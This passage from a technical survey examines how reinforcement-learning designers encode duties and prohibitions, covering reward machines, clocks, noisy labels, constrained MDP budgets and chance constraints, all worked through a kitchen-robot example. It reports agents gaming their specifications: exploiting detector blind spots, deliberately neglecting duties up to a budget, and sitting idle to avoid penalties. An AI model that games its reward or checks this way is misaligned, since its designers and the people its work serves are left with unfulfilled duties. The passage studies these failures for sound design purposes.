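The kitchen machine has one state for each number of steps left and one for no duty, so a deadline of k steps needs k + 1 states. The number stays low because the machine only has to track the oldest duty: one wash clears every pending duty, and a single penalty covers all duties pending when a deadline passes. If the robot handles chicken at steps 1 and 2 and never washes, it receives the penalty p once, at step 4.

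Suppose the designer wants a separate penalty for each breached duty, so that this robot receives another penalty at step 5. After step 2, the machine must distinguish a robot that handled chicken twice from one that handled it only at step 1. The same applies to every pattern of triggers over the last k steps, because each pattern leads to a different sequence of penalties if the robot never washes. The machine therefore needs a separate state for each of the 2ᵏ patterns.

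The number of states is also 2ᵏ if each trigger needs its own discharge. Suppose the robot takes a fresh board whenever it handles chicken and must wash each board within k steps of using it. It takes at most one new board per step, so no two unwashed boards have the same number of steps left, and any subset of the numbers from 1 to k can occur. Each subset needs its own state. If the robot starts from either of two different subsets, washes the oldest boards for as long as the deadlines agree, and then stops washing, the next breach comes at a different time in each case, or in one case not at all. A machine that used the same state for both subsets would therefore be wrong about the next breach in one of the cases.

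For a deadline of 20 steps, this is the difference between 21 states and 1,048,576. The product MDP multiplies either figure by the number of visible states. The larger figure is a worst case. If the kitchen has only two boards, at most two duties can be pending at once, and 211 states are enough: one for no duty, 20 for one duty and 190 for two.

### Duties that pile up without limit

2ᵏ states may be too few even without deadlines. Suppose the robot may use any number of boards and must wash all of them before it docks. A machine with N states cannot keep count, because two of the N + 1 counts from 0 to N must share a state. If using 3 boards and using 5 boards lead to the same state, then after three washes the robot has finished in the first case and has two boards left to wash in the second, but the machine is in the same state in both and gives the same reward for docking.

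Raman and colleagues state that a reward machine can express a non-Markovian reward if a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the histories on which the reward depends. Regular expressions describe exactly the patterns that finite automata recognise, so they cannot express a pattern that requires an unlimited count. If episodes last at most H steps, the count cannot exceed H, so a finite machine exists, but it may be very large.

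*Counting Reward Automata* (2023) adds counters to the machine. Transitions can raise or lower a counter, but not below zero, and the machine can check whether a counter is at zero. One counter is enough for the boards. It goes up by one when the robot dirties a board and down by one when the robot washes a board.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a stack, a list on which the machine can read, add and remove symbols only at the top. A stack suits nested duties. For example, if the robot opens a cupboard and then a box inside it, it has to close the box before the cupboard. A stack is less suited to deadlines, because when all boards have the same time limit, the oldest board is due first but its symbol is at the bottom.

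Either device can make the learning problem enormous. A policy based on the whole stack needs an entry for every possible stack content, and with two or more symbols that number grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also define policies that use only the top few symbols. They prove that this loses nothing if all situations with the same visible state, machine state and top symbols have the same value and the same best actions. The boards without deadlines do not fully meet this condition, because five dirty boards take more work to wash than three and so have a lower value. The best action is still the same in both cases, as long as the reward for a finished kitchen is large enough to justify washing every board. The robot then only needs to know whether any board is left, which the top of the stack shows.

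Their experiments show how much the smaller policy can help. In one task, an agent had to find a treasure in a maze and leave by retracing its path. An agent that saw only the top of the stack learned this in mazes of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 squares, but an agent that saw the whole stack learned it only in the smallest. Of two agents with counters, one succeeded only in the smallest maze and the other in none. The maze was hard for the counter agents because they had to store the entire path as a number. Updating that number was so slow that the researchers think a time limit probably cut episodes short. On a counting task from the earlier work on counters, the best counter agent and the agent that saw only the top of the stack did about equally well.

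The same researchers also tested whether the policy needs access to the machine. An agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then touch two others in an order that depended on the first eight. On the larger of two maps, only the agent with access to the machine learned to do this reliably. An agent without access failed, and so did one that had a recurrent network instead of the machine.

### Clocks for deadlines

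Writing out a state for every remaining step is tedious when a deadline is long and impossible when time is continuous. In December 2025, Roy and colleagues proposed timed reward machines, which use clocks to handle both cases. A transition can require a clock's value to be within certain bounds and can reset the clock to zero.

The washing duty needs two states, *clear* and *pending*, and one clock x. Cutting chicken in *clear* moves the machine to *pending* and resets x to 0. In *pending*, a wash with x ≤ 3 discharges the duty, any other step with x < 3 leaves it pending, and everything else is a breach. To change the deadline to 20 steps, the designer replaces 3 with 20.

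At each decision, the robot also chooses a delay d together with an action a, such as waiting two steps and then washing. A timed machine can also penalize time spent in a state, so the designer could add a small penalty for every step in *pending*.

When clocks show whole numbers, the product MDP has states (s, u, v), where v is the clock reading. The construction treats all readings above the largest number in the machine's conditions as one value, ∞, which keeps the product finite. Q-learning then updates its estimates as follows:

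Q((s, u, v), (d, a)) ← Q((s, u, v), (d, a)) + α [R + γ^(d+1) max Q((s′, u′, v′), (d′, a′)) − Q((s, u, v), (d, a))]

The maximum is over the next delay and action, and α is the learning rate. The exponent is d + 1 because the robot waits d steps and then takes one step to act. Roy and colleagues prove that the estimates lead to an optimal policy if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace.

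A clock lets the designer write a smaller machine, but the robot still has to learn what to do for each combination of machine state and clock reading. In the kitchen, two machine states and five clock readings (0, 1, 2, 3 and ∞) make ten combinations, compared with four states in the original machine. The increase is much larger when duties overlap. If each of 20 pending duties has its own clock with a 20-step limit, the clocks alone have 22²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁶, combinations of readings, while the machine with 1,048,576 states can track the same duties.

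Continuous time also means that an optimal policy may not exist. If the robot must wash in strictly less than three minutes and gains a little from every moment of delay, then for any washing time within the limit, a slightly later one is better. Roy and colleagues therefore look for policies with returns within a small margin of the best possible. One method divides each unit of time into equal fractions, and finer fractions make the product larger. The other, corner-point abstraction, groups clock readings that satisfy the same conditions and considers only delays that bring the clocks close to whole numbers. Its guarantee holds when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

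The experiments used two standard benchmarks, a taxi that picks up a passenger and a walker on a frozen lake, with ten runs per experiment. Counterfactual experiences, which here include other clock readings and delays, raised returns considerably. Corner-point abstraction often did better than whole-number clocks on tasks that required long delays, but it made the product larger. For one taxi task, the product had 51,000 states with whole-number clocks and 1,402,500 with continuous time. The learner visited only 1,050 and 3,148 of these states, respectively, because most combinations never arise.

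Agents with timed machines also earned more reward than agents with ordinary reward machines, but this is weak evidence that timed machines would help in the kitchen, because the tasks rewarded moving slowly and the agents with ordinary machines could not choose delays. For a deadline of a few steps, an ordinary machine with a countdown represents the duty just as well.

### When the labels are wrong

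All these machines depend on the labels they read. In their Pac-Man work, Neufeld and colleagues acknowledge that having a labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems, and suggest that object detection from images could supply the labels. Detectors make mistakes, some much harder to notice than others.

If the detector reports chicken where there was none, the robot has to wash a clean board or incur the penalty p. If the detector misses a wash, the robot incurs p even though it washed the board. Both errors lower the robot's reward, so the designer may notice them. If the detector misses the chicken, the machine stays in u₀ and never penalizes the robot for the dirty board. If it reports a wash that did not happen, the machine returns to u₀ and may even give the robot a bonus.

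These last two errors remove the duty and leave no sign of it in the reward. Suppose the detector misses one chicken in ten, b is 0, and the robot washes whenever the machine shows a pending duty. Its average reward for a chicken meal is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2, compared with 8 under a perfect detector. If the detector misses chicken more often in poor light, the robot can increase its average reward by cutting chicken in the dark.

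Parac and colleagues replace the definite label with a probability for each event. Suppose half of all meals contain chicken, and the robot's only evidence of what it has cut comes from a camera that is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is chicken. By Bayes' rule, a detection means a 90% chance that there was chicken, and no detection still leaves a 10% chance. Detections of rare events are less reliable, even with a good detector. In one of their worked examples, a sensor with 99% accuracy is used to detect coffee machines, which occupy two of 108 squares, and a detection means only a 65% chance that one is there.

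The agent then keeps a probability for each machine state, its belief, and updates it with every label. After a cut without a detection, the kitchen robot's belief is 0.9 for u₀ and 0.1 for u₃. Rewards are averaged over this belief, so letting the deadline pass carries an expected penalty of 0.1p, while a wash reduces reward by 2. With no bonus, washing as a precaution is better than letting the deadline pass only if p exceeds 20, whereas with perfect labels p would only have to exceed 2.

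Their method, Prob-IRM, also learns the machine itself from noisy traces. In the grid office, with one unreliable sensor (two in the task of collecting both coffee and mail), it matched agents with hand-written machines on the two simpler tasks, though it took longer to learn. On the hardest task, visiting four places in order, it succeeded when the sensor was right 90% of the time but did less well at 80%. An older method that treated every label as correct worked with perfect sensors in these tasks but did much worse with noisy ones. In a separate test at 80% reliability, Prob-IRM's performance fell sharply once the sequence reached five places.

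An agent that tracks a duty with beliefs can also stop believing that the duty is pending. In the coffee task with several noisy sensors, the hand-written machine did worse than the learned one because a small chance of a false detection at every step gradually made the agent believe it had finished. The same could happen with a washing duty that has no deadline. If each step carries a 1% chance of falsely detecting a wash, the belief that a wash is still due drops to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, after 50 steps, even though nobody has washed the board.

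Applying these results to duties also calls for caution because Parac and colleagues assume that the agent always learns for certain whether an episode ended in success, in failure or without a result. The method uses this outcome to detect when its machine is wrong. In the kitchen, someone would have to inspect the board after every meal, because otherwise the method could not distinguish a missed trigger from a vegetarian meal.

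When a duty needs only finite memory and the robot can reliably detect the relevant events, representing the duty is largely a solved problem. The designer can write the machine, build the product and rely on the equivalence theorem, but still has to choose b and p. With b = 0 and p = 1, the robot earns 9 by letting the deadline pass and 8 by washing, so it breaches the duty even though the machine records that the duty is pending. Raising p to 3 reduces the reward for letting the deadline pass to 7, which makes washing the better of the two. Docking at once still earns 10 with either value of p.

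## Cost budgets: what a constrained decision process can require

If the designer sets a penalty p, they have to work out how often the robot will neglect the board under that penalty. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead states how many breaches are acceptable on average, and the optimisation finds the penalty.

### The budget and its multiplier

The usual reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP can have several cost functions, each with its own limit. With a single cost function, the limit d acts as a budget:

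maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward under the policy π, and J_c(π) is the expected total cost.

The cost function depends only on the current step, so it can account for a duty triggered earlier only through the product MDP, whose state includes the automaton's state. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines such costs much as a reward machine defines rewards, except that the cost depends only on the automaton's new state. If each violation has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, the total cost of an episode is the number of violations.

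In the kitchen, the machine assigns a cost of 1 when a deadline passes without a wash. Assume for now that docking with a duty pending also has a cost of 1, since otherwise the robot could avoid every cost by docking immediately. Cooking chicken and washing the board gives a reward of 8 and a cost of 0. Both ways of leaving the board dirty give a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, and the vegetarian meal gives a reward of 6 and a cost of 0.

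A robot that cooks chicken every time and neglects the board in a fraction x of episodes earns 8 + 2x on average, at an expected cost of x. If the designer sets d = 0.1, the best policy therefore uses the whole budget, neglecting the board in 10% of episodes and earning an average of 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2.

The price of a breach appears when the constraint moves into the objective. For a number λ ≥ 0, called the Lagrange multiplier, the robot maximises

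J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

so each breach costs it λ points. The best it can do is the larger of 8 and 10 − λ, plus 0.1λ. This comes to 9.1 for λ = 1, 8.2 for λ = 2 and 8.3 for λ = 3. The right multiplier is the one that makes this maximum as small as possible, which is λ = 2, the cost of washing. The minimum, 8.2, equals the best reward under the constraint, a match known as strong duality. The multiplier also gives the value of a larger budget: raising d from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 points.

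At λ = 2, washing and neglecting the board score the same, so the multiplier alone does not make the robot neglect exactly 10% of boards. With a slightly lower multiplier it neglects all of them, and with a slightly higher one it neglects none. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) repeatedly halve an interval around the multiplier, then mix the policies from its two ends. In the kitchen, the mixture would follow the neglectful policy in one episode out of ten.

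If the robot must choose a fixed action in each state, and nothing else in the kitchen is random, it neglects the board either always or never, so under a budget of 0.1 it always washes. But any chance event the robot can see can replace the coin. If it rains on one day in ten and the robot can see the window, a fixed policy can skip the wash on rainy days.

### A budget sets a price for neglect

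A designer may intend d = 0.1 as an allowance for accidents. The kitchen example has no accidents, so every breach under the best policy is deliberate. If the tap failed in 5% of washes and the robot had no time to try again, accidents would use up part of the budget, and the robot would still skip the wash on purpose in about 5% of episodes.

Schmid and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated delivery robot. The robot had to reach a target within 15 steps without entering forbidden areas, using as little movement as possible, and it had to succeed with a probability of 0.6. Under the standard formulation, the best policy kept the robot near the start in some runs instead of sending it to the target. In the simplest of four environments, the average movement cost was 0.96 for failed runs and 16.38 for successful ones. In their tests, tolerating more failures did not reduce the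 movement cost of successful runs and only increased the number of runs in which the robot stayed near the start.

Schmid and colleagues address this by leaving the movement cost of failed runs out of the objective, so that the robot gains nothing by giving up. The remaining failures came from risky manoeuvres close to forbidden areas. The average cost of successful runs fell from 9.21 to 7.04 in an environment with scattered round obstacles, but barely changed in the simplest environment. They recommend this approach for irreversible failures, such as a plane crash, where any fuel saved is irrelevant. They consider the standard formulation reasonable for reversible failures, such as letting a room reach 26 °C in summer when the target is 23 °C.

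In the kitchen example, the remedy removes the advantage of neglecting boards but gives the robot no reason to wash the last 10% of them. Suppose washing has a cost of 2, neglect has a cost of 0, and compliance is required in 90% of episodes. The new formulation lets the optimiser give each episode a weight between 0 and 1, as long as the expected weight of compliant episodes reaches 0.9. A robot that washes 90% of boards has a weighted cost of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. A robot that washes every board can have a weight of 0.9 on each episode, which also gives 1.8. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge such ties and propose a second optimisation to pick the safest of the tied policies, which in the kitchen is the one that always washes.

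The direct way to require the duty every time is to set d = 0. The best policy then washes every board and earns 8, and any multiplier of at least 2 is optimal. A fixed penalty above 2 would have the same effect, so at d = 0 the constraint loses its advantage over a large enough penalty.

Under a zero budget, if the tap sometimes fails, the only permitted meal is vegetarian, because no policy that cooks chicken can guarantee zero breaches. A zero budget also makes learning hard. Zhang and colleagues report that with a limit close to 0, agents often either stop improving or exceed the limit, partly because a single mistake in an episode of thousands of steps can exceed it.

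Quint and colleagues handle a zero limit by restricting the robot's actions instead of adjusting a multiplier. Before each action, their program simulates the automaton's next step and switches to the agent's next-best action if the step would be a violation. In the kitchen, this would block docking while a duty is pending and leave washing as the only option on the last permitted step. Looking one step ahead is enough there because the robot can always wash immediately. If the sink were three steps away, the program would intervene too late unless the designer moved the automaton's violation state earlier, to the last moment when the robot could still reach the sink.

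### Expected breaches and the chance of any breach

The expected number of breaches equals the probability of a breach when an episode has at most one duty, but the two can differ when it has more. Suppose an episode is a day with ten chicken meals, each with its own board, its own washing duty and the usual rewards. Over ten days, a robot that neglects one board each day has the same average number of breaches per day as a robot that neglects all ten boards on a single day, but it has a breach on ten times as many days.

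A requirement on the probability that anything goes wrong during an episode is called a joint chance constraint. It is not a sum of costs over steps, which is what a CMDP needs. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, convert it into one with two extra binary variables. The flag ξ starts at 1, drops to 0 at the first violation and stays there. The variable ψ records the drop:

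ψₜ₊₁ = ξₜ − ξₜ₊₁

It equals 1 at the first violation and 0 at every other step. Its expected value at step t is therefore the probability that the first violation happens at step t. A process can have only one first violation, so these probabilities add up without double counting:

E[ψ₁ + ψ₂ + …] = P(at least one violation)

A budget of ε on the expected sum of ψ therefore means exactly that the probability of at least one violation is at most ε. To apply this to duties, the designer adds a breach state to the reward machine and counts entering it as a violation.

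Earlier researchers had used the flag ξ for processes with a fixed last step, where constraining the flag's expected value at that step is enough. Cordiano and colleagues add ψ because their processes have no last step. They also prove strong duality for their problem, so a penalty on the first violation can replace the constraint.

Before researchers used such flags, they commonly relied on Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one event is at most the sum of the events' probabilities. To limit the chance of any dirty board to 10%, the designer could allow a 1% chance for each of the ten boards. A budget on the expected number of breaches applies the same bound. Such a budget guarantees that a policy meets the chance constraint, but it also rules out some policies that would meet it.

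In the ten-meal kitchen, those extra policies are worth ruling out. Once the robot has neglected one board, the flag is down, and neglecting more boards that day doesn't count further against the constraint. The best policy under a 10% chance constraint therefore neglects all ten boards on one day in ten.

The designer can also impose the limit on every episode. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that keeps the unused budget in the state and makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget. A robot with a limit of one breach per day would neglect exactly one board every day. With any limit below 1, it could not neglect any boards, because breaches are counted in whole numbers.

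| Requirement for a ten-meal day | A best policy | Average breaches per day | Average reward per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 expected breaches | neglect all ten boards on 1% of days | 0.1 | 80.2 |
| At most a 10% chance of any breach | neglect all ten boards on 10% of days | 1 | 82 |
| Never more than one breach | neglect one board every day | 1 | 82 |
| No breaches | wash every board | 0 | 80 |

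The chance constraint suits failures that ruin the whole episode, such as a crash, after which further violations hardly matter. Each dirty board is a separate risk to whoever eats from it next, so the number of violations is the better cost for the washing duty.

Belzner and Wirsing (2021), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two. They require the total cost to be zero with at least a given probability, but during training the cost counts every violation, because a count gives the learner more information than a single pass or fail. They also require a stated confidence in the result, since the learner observes only a sample of episodes. With a uniform prior over the robot's compliance rate, 28 consecutive episodes without a violation give 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%. No number of such episodes gives any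 such confidence that the rate is exactly 100%, so sampling cannot confirm that a robot meets a budget of zero.

### Distant deadlines under a discount factor

The kitchen's sums are undiscounted, but both Quint and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues define constraints with discounted costs. Discounting weakens duties with distant deadlines. With γ = 0.9, a breach recorded 50 steps later has a weight of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. The penalty for that breach must exceed 2/0.9⁵⁰, or about 388, to outweigh an immediate washing cost of 2, whereas without discounting it would only need to exceed 2.

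The figure of 388 applies when the robot has to wash now or not at all, perhaps because someone is about to shut off the water. If it can also wash on the last permitted step, the wash and the penalty are discounted equally there, and a penalty above 2 is again enough. The robot then waits until that step and washes if nothing prevents it, because a loss of 2 that comes 50 steps later counts as only about 0.01 now.

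A discounted budget can fail to enforce a duty at all if the deadline falls late enough in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, a breach 22 steps after the start has a weight of 0.9²², or about 0.098. A robot whose deadline falls at that step can therefore neglect the board in every episode without exceeding a discounted budget of d = 0.1.

The designer could shrink the budget to compensate. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the gap between a constraint on cumulative cost and a limit δ on the probability of any unsafe state during steps 0 to T. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. Without discounting, the subtracted amounts add up to δ, so the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, and the probability of reaching any unsafe state is therefore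 also at most δ. With discounting, the probability can exceed δ by an amount of order δT(1 − γ). This excess is small when γ is close enough to 1, but with γ = 0.9 and T = 50, T(1 − γ) is 5, so the excess could be larger than δ.

The paper's correction replaces the subtracted constant with a smaller one, which leaves a discounted allowance of δγᵀ over the whole episode. The same factor, γᵀ, appears in a result by Zhang and colleagues, who show that if the expected discounted cost is at most εγᵀ from every state the agent visits, the expected cost of each step within the next T steps is at most ε. With γ = 0.9, T = 50 and a limit of 0.1, the corrected budget is about 0.0005. This is strict enough for the latest possible breach but far too strict for an early one, which it would permit in only about one episode in 2,000.

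Leaving the cost undiscounted is simpler. Cordiano and colleagues discount only the objective, so a breach uses up the same share of the budget whenever it happens. The best action can then depend on how much time has passed, because later rewards shrink while the cost of a breach does not. Cordiano and colleagues therefore add the current discount weight, γᵗ, to the state.

### Requirements that hold after every history

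An ordinary budget concerns the average over whole episodes, measured from the start. Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, object that a policy can satisfy such a budget and still behave unacceptably after some histories, because cheap episodes offset expensive ones. They impose the limit on the rest of the process after every history that the policy can produce:

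V_c(h) ≤ θ(sₜ) for every reachable history h

Here h is the sequence of states and actions so far, V_c(h) is the expected cost from then on, and θ(sₜ) is a limit that may differ from state to state. Gan and Mandal discount the cost, but in the kitchen example we can use the plain sum, and we set the limit to 0.1 in every state.

Suppose the robot makes its random choice when the duty arises. After *chicken, serve*, it washes with probability 0.9 and docks with probability 0.1, so the expected cost from then on is 0.1, exactly the limit. The expected cost is also 0.1 after each earlier history. After a wash it is 0, and once the robot has docked there is no further cost. The policy therefore satisfies the requirement after every history but still neglects 10% of boards.

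Now suppose the robot tosses the coin at the start of the episode and remembers the result. If the result is part of the recorded state, the robot is certain to neglect the board after some reachable history. The expected cost after that history is 1, so the constraint rules the policy out.

If the coin is private, whether the constraint permits the policy depends on how the robot neglects the board. Gan and Mandal define a policy as a rule that gives action probabilities for each history of states and actions, and that history does not include a private coin. Suppose the robot washes the board after nine meals in ten and docks right after serving the tenth. Its actions then have the same probabilities as if it had tossed the coin at the moment of duty, so the constraint permits them. Suppose instead that it washes at step 3 on good days and lets the deadline pass on bad days. Waiting at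 step 3 then reveals that it is a bad day. The expected cost after *chicken, serve, wait* is 1, so the constraint excludes this policy.

The subprocess constraint therefore rules out neglect that can be predicted from the history. In the ten-meal kitchen, it also prevents the robot from neglecting all ten boards on the same day, because neglect of the other nine would be predictable after the first. It still allows a 10% chance of neglect at the last moment. The designer could set the limit to 0 wherever a duty is pending, but this has the same drawbacks as d = 0.

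The state-wise constraint of Zhang and colleagues comes closer to what the designer wants, because it limits the expected cost after the robot has chosen its action. Choosing to dock with a dirty board has an expected cost of 1, however unlikely that choice was, so a limit of 0.1 rules out both coin tosses. The constraint still allows for accidents. If the tap fails in 5% of washes, choosing to wash has an expected cost of 0.05, which is within the limit. A budget on the episode's average cost does not distinguish bad luck from deliberate neglect in this way.

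Gan and Mandal's main results concern how much memory a policy needs. In an ordinary CMDP, a stationary (memoryless) policy can be optimal, but under subprocess constraints it may not be. Suppose half of the robot's orders come from a hospital ward, with a limit of 0, and half from a staff canteen, with a limit of 1. Once the robot has served the meal, the state shows that a wash is due but not where the meal went, and the limit at that state is 1. A stationary policy has to treat both kinds of order alike, so it must wash every board and earns 8. A policy that remembers the order can leave the canteen's boards unwashed and earns 9 on average. Gan and Mandal's own example has the same structure. Its best stationary policy is worth 0, and a history-dependent one is worth γ/2.

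In this kitchen, adding the source of the order to the state would remove the difference. In general, finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, even when small violations of the limits are allowed. This means that no fast algorithm exists for the problem unless one exists for a large class of notoriously difficult problems. Gan and Mandal prove this by translating a logical puzzle into a decision process. Each variable in the puzzle becomes a state that the agent can reach by several routes. A stationary policy behaves the same way in that state whichever route the agent took, so its choice there acts as the variable's truth value.

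Policies with memory are easier to compute, although listing an action for every history would take exponential space. For each state, the value-set iteration algorithm finds the combinations of expected reward and expected cost that a permitted policy can achieve. It starts with sets guaranteed to contain all these combinations and shrinks them until they stop changing. While acting, the agent keeps a target pair of reward and cost and updates it after each step, so the pair summarizes the history. For the kitchen robot with its coin, the target would start at (8.2, 0.1) and become (−1.8, 0.1) after the meal, since only the washing remains.

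For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the required precision. The resulting policy comes close to the best reward and may exceed each limit by a small, chosen amount. There is little evidence so far that the method works in practice, as the published example has only four states and five actions. The method also needs a model of the environment, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of separate cost functions, which would soon become a problem for a designer who wanted a separate budget for each of many duties.

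### Constraints learned from labelled episodes

All of these methods assume that someone can write down the constraint. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, learned it from trajectories labelled safe or unsafe. They trained a recurrent network that keeps a summary vector h of the trajectory so far and outputs a probability that each step is safe. The product of these probabilities is the network's estimate of the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. The agent then maximises reward while keeping the proportion of safe trajectories at or above a set minimum, and its policy takes both h and the current state as input.

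For each task they collected about 400,000 trajectories from an agent trained without constraints, and a script labelled them using a rule hidden from the learner. The rules limited recent behaviour. A simulated walker had to keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold, and a simulated car could not spend more than 15% of the last 20 steps outside a zone. The trained networks classified 97–99% of trajectories correctly, and the agents with access to h learned policies that respected the constraints while earning good rewards. The target was compliance in 90% of trajectories, the same tolerance as a budget of 0.1 in the kitchen.

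Low and Kumar also trained a version whose policy and value estimates did not receive h. It performed decently on almost all tasks, though worse than the version with h on Walker, Hopper and Car-Circle. They suggest that it learned associations between the current state and the hidden history. This is plausible for limits on recent behaviour, since a walker that is moving fast now was probably moving fast a moment ago. Such associations would not help the kitchen robot, which sees the same thing after either meal, so these results are not evidence that a robot could manage event-triggered duties without memory.

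To make the constraint easier to optimise, Low and Kumar replace the average probability of safety with a stricter condition on the average logarithm of that probability, which incidentally discourages budgeted neglect. Suppose the network gives a neglected board a 1% chance of being safe and a washed one nearly 100%. A 90% target then permits neglect in no more than about 2.3% of episodes (ln 0.9 / ln 0.01) instead of 10%. The version without the stricter condition missed the 90% target on every task.

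The definition of safety also limits which duties the network could learn. A trajectory counts as safe only if every segment of it is safe, so later actions cannot make up for an unsafe segment. The definition therefore covers safety properties, such as the washing duty with its deadline, but not a washing duty without a deadline, which the agent can still fulfill by washing later.

Later research has mostly pursued other aims. Cordiano and colleagues, Schmid and colleagues, and Gan and Mandal all take a constraint stated by the designer and study how to satisfy it. Parac and colleagues come closer to Low and Kumar's aim. Their method learns a reward machine from noisy traces and the outcome of each episode, but the machine specifies what to reward and sets no limit on how often the agent may fail.

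## Why penalties express prohibitions more readily than obligations

A cost budget limits only the events the designer chooses to count, and these are mostly events that should not happen. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers have used constrained reinforcement learning almost exclusively for safety. In the kitchen, a cost for dropping a knife takes one line to write, but a cost for leaving the board dirty needs a reward machine and a deadline. If the designer writes only the easy costs, the robot may avoid them all by never cooking.

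### The argument for an asymmetry

The argument that penalties favour prohibitions has five premises:

1. An agent incurs a penalty when something happens.
2. A forbidden act happens at a particular time.
3. An omission has no time of its own until a deadline fixes one.
4. Costs are never negative and start at zero. If the agent is able to do nothing, and every forbidden outcome requires an act, then doing nothing satisfies every prohibition.
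5. Doing nothing does not discharge a duty that an event has already triggered.

The conclusion is that a designer who lists costs tends to list prohibitions, and that the agent's safest policy is then inactivity.

Cutting chicken triggers both the duty to wash the board and the ban on cutting salad on it before it is washed. A prompt wash ends both. If the robot cuts chicken, serves it and then waits, it never breaches the ban, but it breaches the duty when step 4 passes.

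The safest policy does not always score highest, because a robot that never cooks earns nothing. Suppose every meal carries a 1% risk of an accident with a penalty of c, and the best meal earns 8 before any penalty. Cooking that meal earns 8 − 0.01c on average and waiting earns 0, so the robot stops cooking only if c exceeds 800. The argument therefore holds only if penalties are large compared with the rewards, or if a rule puts avoiding penalties first.

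### Agents that stay at home

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues trained a simulated merchant to gather wood and ore and sell them at a market on the far side of a map. Bandits attack in dangerous areas, and the merchant must cross one to reach the market. When its only norm was a ban on dangerous areas, the merchant never breached the ban but made no progress, circling near its home until the episode timed out.

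The researchers then added a duty to reach the market before sunset once the merchant had left home, and ranked it above the ban. The merchant crossed the first dangerous area but avoided a second one, even though the route through it offered more resources, so the ban still guided its behaviour wherever the duty left a choice. In another experiment, they forced the merchant to move towards the market to keep it from getting trapped around its home, which removed the option of inactivity.

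In their 2026 Pac-Man paper, Neufeld and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car whose highest priority is to avoid collisions. The car can drive to the user's destination or ignore the user and stay in the garage. If there is no chance of a collision in the garage, strict priority keeps the car there, because any trip carries some risk. In the kitchen example, a penalty of 1,000 stops the robot from cooking when the risk is 1%, but when the risk is 0.01%, the penalty would have to exceed 80,000. Strict priority stops the robot at any risk above zero.

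Agents can also get stuck in inactivity when a better policy exists. Roy, Girgis and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal under five constraints, including bans on jumping and on entering lava. The agent could solve the task under each constraint alone. Under all five, it satisfied the constraints but failed the task entirely, settling on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking a constraint. The researchers then added a constraint that the agent must reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and it learned to satisfy all six constraints at once. This extra constraint works as an obligation whose deadline is the end of the episode.

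Rewards for safety can have the same effect as penalties for danger. *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors* (2022) describes a driving agent that earned a reward at every step for keeping a measure of risk low. The agent learned to stand still with the emergency brake on. Its designers reduced the problem by multiplying the reward by a factor that depended on speed, so that a stationary car earned none of this reward.

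### Penalties for doing nothing

A designer can penalize waiting as well as acting. The driving simulator CARLA, for example, has a "vehicle blocked" infraction. According to *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a car that stays put after a crash until the scenario times out and the other vehicles disappear might incur a smaller penalty than one that drives on, but it risks this infraction, which can end the route.

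It is hard to decide which step to penalize for an omission. The kitchen robot can wait at step 3 without breaching its duty, but waiting again at step 4 is a breach. The robot does the same thing both times, and only the deadline makes the second wait a breach, by turning the duty from a liveness property into a safety property.

The designer could instead penalize every step of delay. At 1 point per step, a robot that expects to stay in the kitchen for more than two further steps loses less by washing at once, which takes 2 points, than by never washing. This penalizes the omission without setting a deadline, but it replaces the duty to wash with a penalty the robot can trade off against other rewards. The designer still has not decided how long a board may stay dirty.

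A forbidden act happens at a definite time, but the program may need a memory to recognise it as a breach. Cutting salad on the board is a breach only while a wash is due, and the robot cannot see whether one is due. The salad ban therefore also needs a reward machine, but a simpler one with two states, "wash due" and "no wash due", and no countdown.

### When doing nothing breaks a rule

An agent sometimes has to act to comply with a prohibition. If it is driving a car, for example, it has to keep steering to comply with "do not crash." *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) points out that doing nothing is often safe for a cleaning robot but is likely to cause a crash if the agent is driving on a highway. The agent may not have chosen to set off, since it might take over from a human driver when the car is already moving.

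In the kitchen, too, a robot can breach a prohibition by waiting, as when a pot is on a lit burner and the rule is "Do not let the pot boil over." Like a duty, a ban on an outcome that will happen by itself requires the agent to act. The premise excludes such cases by requiring that forbidden outcomes occur only if the agent acts, but whether this holds depends on the environment, so a designer cannot check it by reading the list of penalties.

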